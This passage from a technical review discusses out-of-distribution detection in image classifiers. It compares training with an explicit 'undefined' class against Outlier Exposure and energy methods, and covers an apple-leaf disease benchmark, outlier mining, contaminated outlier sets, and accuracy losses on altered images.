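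The tendency that Kang and colleagues describe could even help an undefined class. If half the training examples are outliers and the rest are divided equally among ten classes, the best constant guess is 50% "undefined" and 5% for each class. A network that reverts to this guess would reject the input. Kang and colleagues tested a related idea without training on outliers. Their network predicted rewards, which were 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that predicts these averages should abstain. Their network abstained more often as the images became less familiar.

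However, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural images from outside ImageNet's classes tended to have larger features than ImageNet images, so outliers don't always have small features. PreLoad's curve therefore probably helps on realistic outliers for some networks and datasets and hurts for others, which would fit its nearly equal results with a free logit.

### Bounded pixels and unbounded dates

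Real images have pixel values within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image scaled by 10,000 can reach a classifier only through a fault. One fault that does happen is failing to divide pixel values of 0 to 255 by 255, which makes every image 255 times too large, well beyond the median factor of 8.1 at which noise fooled the CIFAR-10 network. But checking that all values lie within the permitted range would catch this error without changing the network.

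Keeping images within the normal pixel range doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise images to that range, and the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of them. The theorems about PreLoad describe only what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't cover these images. Within the normal range, an undefined class relies on its training outliers, and a free logit can work without a guarantee. On ordinary uniform noise, the free logit had an FPR95 of zero or nearly zero for all five sets of training classes.

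The guarantee is more relevant when an input, such as a date, has no natural upper limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, prove that scaling only some of the inputs is enough to cause overconfidence. The inputs that stay fixed add a constant to the first layer, so the original theorem applies to the rest. They trained a ReLU network to predict the stage of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and its date, using data from 2005 to 2008. Its calibration error was 0.10 on test scans from the same period, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on even later ones. Averaging over plausible weights in the last layer reduced the two later errors to 0.38 and 0.34.

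The samples were small, with only 11 scans in the latest group, and the network's predictions had become much less accurate. Still, the example shows that a gap of several years may be enough to cause trouble. Hoffmann and Klein did not test an undefined class. PreLoad would eventually reject scans with late enough dates, but its theorems don't establish whether that would take ten years or a thousand. The "undefined" label would also be false, since the correct diagnoses for these patients are on the network's list.

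### Layer normalisation

Many current networks avoid unlimited confidence without an extra class because they use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, separately for each input. If an input makes all the activations ten times larger, normalisation almost exactly cancels the change. Rashid and colleagues point out that later layers, including the logits, therefore remain bounded, so the network cannot become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Batch normalisation does not impose this bound because it uses averages over the training data instead.

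Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how layer normalisation affects extrapolation in infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. With a single normalised layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random starting points stays bounded for every training set. This result depends on how training finds the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weight settings fit the training data equally well but allow arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

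Bounded logits can still give high confidence. For example, logits of 14 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.9998%. PreLoad cannot guarantee anything stronger than bounded logits if the network normalises its features just before the last layer, as transformers usually do. The features are then bounded, so their squares are too, and the undefined logit may never exceed the others. Only the weaker theorem still holds, and its conclusion would also be true of the same network without an undefined class.

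## A 2026 test on apple-leaf photographs and the choice of outliers

Most of the experiments so far used small benchmark pictures. Devesh Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, from May 2026, compares detectors on a more practical task, recognising diseases in photographs of apple leaves. A network with an explicit outlier class rejected unfamiliar pictures almost perfectly after training on only 1,600 outliers.

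### Leaves, cars, textures and flowers

The study used 15,675 photographs, each showing one of five conditions: scab, rust, powdery mildew, frog-eye leaf spot or a healthy leaf. Every classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The training outliers came from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs outside ImageNet's usual thousand classes that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The unseen test sets contained cars, textures and flowers. Shah considers flowers the most important test because they look most like leaves.

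The table gives the AUROC on each test set. Accuracy is the average over the five leaf conditions.

| Method | Trains on outliers | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | No | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score of the same network | No | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Independent sigmoids | No | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
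| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Explicit outlier class | Yes | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The baseline's AUROC on flowers was 0.415, which is worse than guessing. Elsewhere the study gives it as 0.58, almost exactly 1 − 0.415, so one of the two figures may come from a reversed score. The baseline was nearly useless on flowers in either case. Shah also describes the energy score alone as a meaningful improvement, but it raised AUROC by at most 0.034 and lowered it on flowers.

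### An uneven comparison

Shah names energy fine-tuning the best practical method and excludes the explicit class from the ranking, treating it as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start of training. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures and also need to know which pictures are outliers. The cars, textures and flowers were equally new to all three methods. Anyone who can collect outliers for one of these methods can use them for the others, so the need for labelled outliers is not a good reason to exclude the explicit class.

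A better reason for caution is that the network used six independent sigmoids, one for each leaf condition and one for outliers, instead of a softmax with an explicit class. Their probabilities need not add up to one, so a flower could get 90% for rust and 99% for "outlier". With perfect training, the outlier sigmoid would still equal the ideal undefined probability in a softmax, but it works more like the shared discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. Another reason is that sigmoids helped even without outliers in training, raising the AUROC on flowers to 0.794, not far below Outlier Exposure.

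The methods also started from different weights. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the trained leaf classifier and used a low learning rate so that the outlier loss would not overwhelm classification. The model with the explicit class started from the ImageNet weights, because adding a class to the trained classifier would have disrupted its features. The ImageNet weights encode many kinds of objects, and training on leaves alone may have erased some of that information before the other two methods introduced outliers.

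When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained such methods in exactly the same way, their average results were nearly equal, so the setup probably explains most of the 0.17 gap between the explicit class and Outlier Exposure on flowers. Another of Shah's measurements supports this explanation. The energy-tuned network reached an AUROC of 0.98 on flowers when each image was scored by the distance from its features to those of the five nearest training leaves. The network's features therefore separated flowers from leaves almost as well as the explicit class did, but its energy score did not use all of that information. Shah also reports only one figure per method, so the effect of chance is unknown.

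The experiment is good evidence that a modest collection of varied photographs can teach a network to reject cars, textures and flowers without reducing its accuracy on leaves. It cannot show that an undefined class beats Outlier Exposure under equal training. It also did not test leaves from other crops or apple leaves with an unlisted disease, which are the inputs most likely to mislead a grower. Shah dropped the original dataset's rarer classes to simplify the task, some of which might have provided such a test.

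### Outliers near the boundary

Because the ideal undefined probability depends on a density ratio, the choice of training outliers determines which differences the network must learn. To separate apple leaves from ImageNet-O, the network may only need to check whether a leaf fills the frame. A pear leaf would pass that check. If the outliers included pear leaves, the network would also need features such as the shape of the leaf's edge. To reject an unlisted apple disease, it would need features of the spots themselves.

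A large collection may contain a few such difficult outliers among many easy ones. In training, each outlier pushes the undefined logit up with a strength equal to one minus its current undefined probability. Suppose 990 of 1,000 outliers have an undefined probability of 99.9%, and the other ten have one of 40%. The average push is 0.007. If the network trains only on the 100 outliers with the lowest undefined probabilities, the average rises to 0.061, and nearly all of it comes from the ten difficult ones.

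Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) use this idea in *ATOM* to train a softmax with an undefined class. Before each pass through the data, the network scores 400,000 random outliers, which are sorted by their probability of the undefined class, and 100,000 are selected for training. To defend against deliberate attacks, the method also makes small changes to half the outliers in each batch, chosen to lower that probability as much as possible.

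On CIFAR-100, selecting outliers this way instead of at random reduced the share of unseen outliers accepted from 51.5% to 32.3%. With selection but without the defensive changes, the share was 36.9%, so selection mattered more than the changes. But selection alone gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without the changes accepted 99.9% of attacked outliers, compared with 20.6% for the full method.

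The hardest outliers are not always the best choice. The next table gives the share of unseen outliers accepted when the method skips some of the hardest outliers in the Tiny Images pool before selecting.

| Training classes | Skip none | Skip 12.5% | Skip 25% | Skip 50% | Skip 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 2.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24 | 1.69 | 2.34 | 4.03 | 5.35 |
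| CIFAR-100 | 44.38 | 26.91 | 32.43 | 32.30 | 38.56 |

Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures. A good network gives these a low probability of being undefined, so the sorting puts them among the hardest "outliers", and training then teaches the network to classify them as undefined. When Chen and colleagues used ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none of the hardest outliers worked best, and the CIFAR-100 figure fell to 15.5%.

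Skipping also throws away genuine outliers. A wolf can get the same low undefined probability as a dog that is in the pool by mistake, so both can be skipped, even though the wolf is one of the most useful examples. For CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues used validation images to choose how much to skip and chose 50%, although 12.5% would have done better on the test sets.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also supports using outliers close to the training classes. It applied Outlier Exposure to CIFAR-100 networks, using house numbers, CIFAR-10 images or generated images similar to CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

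Selecting outliers changes what the undefined probability means. If training uses only a quarter of the pool but gives outliers the same total weight, each selected kind of image becomes four times as common among the outliers, so its ideal odds of being undefined are four times as high. A user who wants probabilities for the original pool has to correct for this.

### Training classes among the outliers

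Suppose a training set has equal numbers of labelled images and outliers, but 10% of the outliers are really ordinary images of the training classes. For every 100 labelled images of a certain kind, the outlier set contains ten more like them. If no genuine outlier looks similar, the ideal undefined probability for such an image is 10/110, or about 9%. In general, with r outliers per labelled image and a share ρ of them in-distribution, it is

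$$P(\text{undefined}\mid x)=\frac{r\rho}{1+r\rho}$$

The size of the outlier set therefore matters as much as its purity. If the outlier set is ten times the size of the labelled set and 10% of it is in-distribution, the classifier gives ordinary images a 50% probability of belonging to the "undefined" class. The in-distribution share would have to fall to 1% to bring that probability back to 9%.

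When the contamination has the same mix of images as the labelled training data, it raises the ideal undefined probabilities without changing their order, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Uneven contamination is worse. For example, if there are ten equally common classes, as many outliers as labelled images, and 10% of the outliers are contamination consisting only of cats, the ideal undefined probability is 50% for cats and unchanged for the other nine classes. Contamination of some kind probably also caused Zhang and LeCun's higher error rates on STL-10.

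Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured how moving half of the CIFAR training images into the outlier pool affects Outlier Exposure. The table gives the average FPR95 of the energy score on six test sets.

| In-distribution share of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 50.1 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 57.8 |
| 90% | 16.8 | 78.0 |
| 95% | 28.1 | 82.3 |
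| No training on outliers | 33.4 | 74.7 |

Contamination of 10% did little harm. At 90%, training on outliers was worse than training without them for CIFAR-100, but it still helped on CIFAR-10. The results might differ with an undefined class, because these experiments used only equal-probability targets.

Contaminating images do extra damage because the network is confident about them. The Outlier Exposure loss includes $-\log p_k$ for every class, which grows without limit as $p_k$ approaches zero. Fukuda and Aizawa replace it with the first t terms of its power series:

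$$\sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p_k)^n}{n}$$

(The printed formula has n! in the denominator, but the series for $-\log p_k$ requires n.) With 30 terms, the sum never exceeds 4.0, so an image that the classifier labels confidently has less influence. At 95% contamination, truncating the series lowered the FPR95 from 28.1 to 11.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 82.3 to 61.3 on CIFAR-100. An undefined class has a similar weakness, since a cat image mislabelled as undefined affects training almost as strongly as any outlier can when the classifier gives it an undefined probability of 1%.

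### Which class, or any class

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a classifier learns which class an image resembles most, not whether it belongs to any of them. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, and the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 0.537.

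They also estimated the best result that any score based on a network's features could achieve, by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of the test outliers, which a real user would not have. On the ImageNet-OOD test set, even the largest network fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a threshold, but training a network to label dogs "undefined" encourages it to learn how they differ from cats. Li and colleagues accept this, and call an extra class the "most natural" way to correct the mismatch. They add that the extra examples must share some structure and represent the outliers that the system will meet. They consider this unrealistic in many applications, such as driving, where each unexpected object may be different.

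Their own test of an extra class used only cups and skyscrapers as outliers, so it provides little evidence of what a varied collection can achieve. The apple-leaf results are more encouraging, but a grower would still have to anticipate that someone might photograph a pear leaf.

### Familiar classes in changed styles

Li and colleagues also found that Outlier Exposure can make a classifier less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then tested them on the same classes in two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these tests. Part of the loss may come from the choice of outliers, which were shrunken ImageNet photographs. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to make less confident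 predictions on images that resemble ImageNet photographs. This would not explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports similar losses in accuracy on images with added noise. The table gives the percentage of these images that each network classified correctly. DUL is the paper's own method.

| Training classes | Outliers | No outliers | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning | DUL |
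|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 87.35 | 72.57 | 79.03 | 88.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.35 | 80.51 | 83.67 | 87.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 55.95 | 45.48 | 48.14 | 56.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 55.95 | 46.25 | 50.00 | 56.19 |
| ImageNet-200 | Other ImageNet classes | 74.84 | 74.75 | 73.31 | 75.59 |

Outlier Exposure with ImageNet-RC lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images only from 96.11% to 96.04%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Shah's accuracy figures have the same limitation, because the training and test photographs came from a random split of the same set.

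The loss nearly disappeared on ImageNet-200, but Outlier Exposure also did little for detection there. The weight of the outlier loss also matters. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, a weight of 0.0005 cut the FPR95 from 35.2 to 8.4 and raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. Increasing the weight to 0.5 lowered the FPR95 only to 5.6 but raised the error to 18.5%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two aims. They prove that if noisy images and outliers are similar enough, training the network to assign outliers equal probabilities across classes raises the lowest possible cross-entropy on noisy images. But cross-entropy also rises when a network becomes less confident in a correct label, so the theorem explains lost confidence better than wrong answers.

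DUL separates the two aims. The network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, and training widens that distribution on outliers while holding its average steady. The average for an outlier can therefore stay at 90% dog and 10% cat, while the wider spread marks it as unfamiliar.

### Leaving out the undefined label

An undefined class also keeps the two questions separate, so it might avoid the loss of accuracy. The user could ignore the undefined probability and rescale the other K probabilities to sum to one. In an ideal network, though, the top class would be the same as with Outlier Exposure. In the formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues, ideal Outlier Exposure brings the class probabilities closer together but keeps their order. Neither ideal network would therefore lose accuracy from training on outliers.

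The undefined class should have an advantage when networks make errors, as real ones do. Suppose a cat-dog network gives a cartoon cat a 1% chance of belonging to the training classes, and a 90% chance of being a cat if it does. Ideal Outlier Exposure gives 50.4% for cat and 49.6% for dog. Their logits differ by just 0.016, so an error of 0.02 in that difference could make dog the more likely class. With an undefined class, the probabilities are 99% undefined, 0.9% cat and 0.1% dog. The cat and dog logits then differ by 2.2, and rescaling those two probabilities to sum to 1 gives 90% for cat.

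Training adds to this advantage because the gradient on the class logits shrinks as the undefined probability approaches one, whereas Outlier Exposure keeps pushing those logits toward equal values. However, rescaling cannot restore evidence that training has removed from the shared features.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured this. Li and colleagues tested accuracy only with Outlier Exposure, and Zhang and colleagues note that their theory does not directly cover detectors with an extra output. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a classifier with an undefined class and reported how well it detected outliers, but not how accurately it classified familiar objects in changed styles. A suitable test would train both methods on the same outliers and report accuracy on altered images with and without the undefined label.

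Rescaling helps only if the system answers. If it rejects the cartoon cat because the undefined probability is 99%, the user never sees the correct label. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the application. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that classifiers need not cope with every change of style, because some changes make the task impossible. A classifier should still diagnose a slightly blurred leaf, but perhaps not one mostly hidden behind a hand. Shah did not test a detector designed to tolerate harmless changes, because alterations stronger than those used in training made the leaves unrecognisable. Photographs from other orchards and cameras would have avoided that problem.
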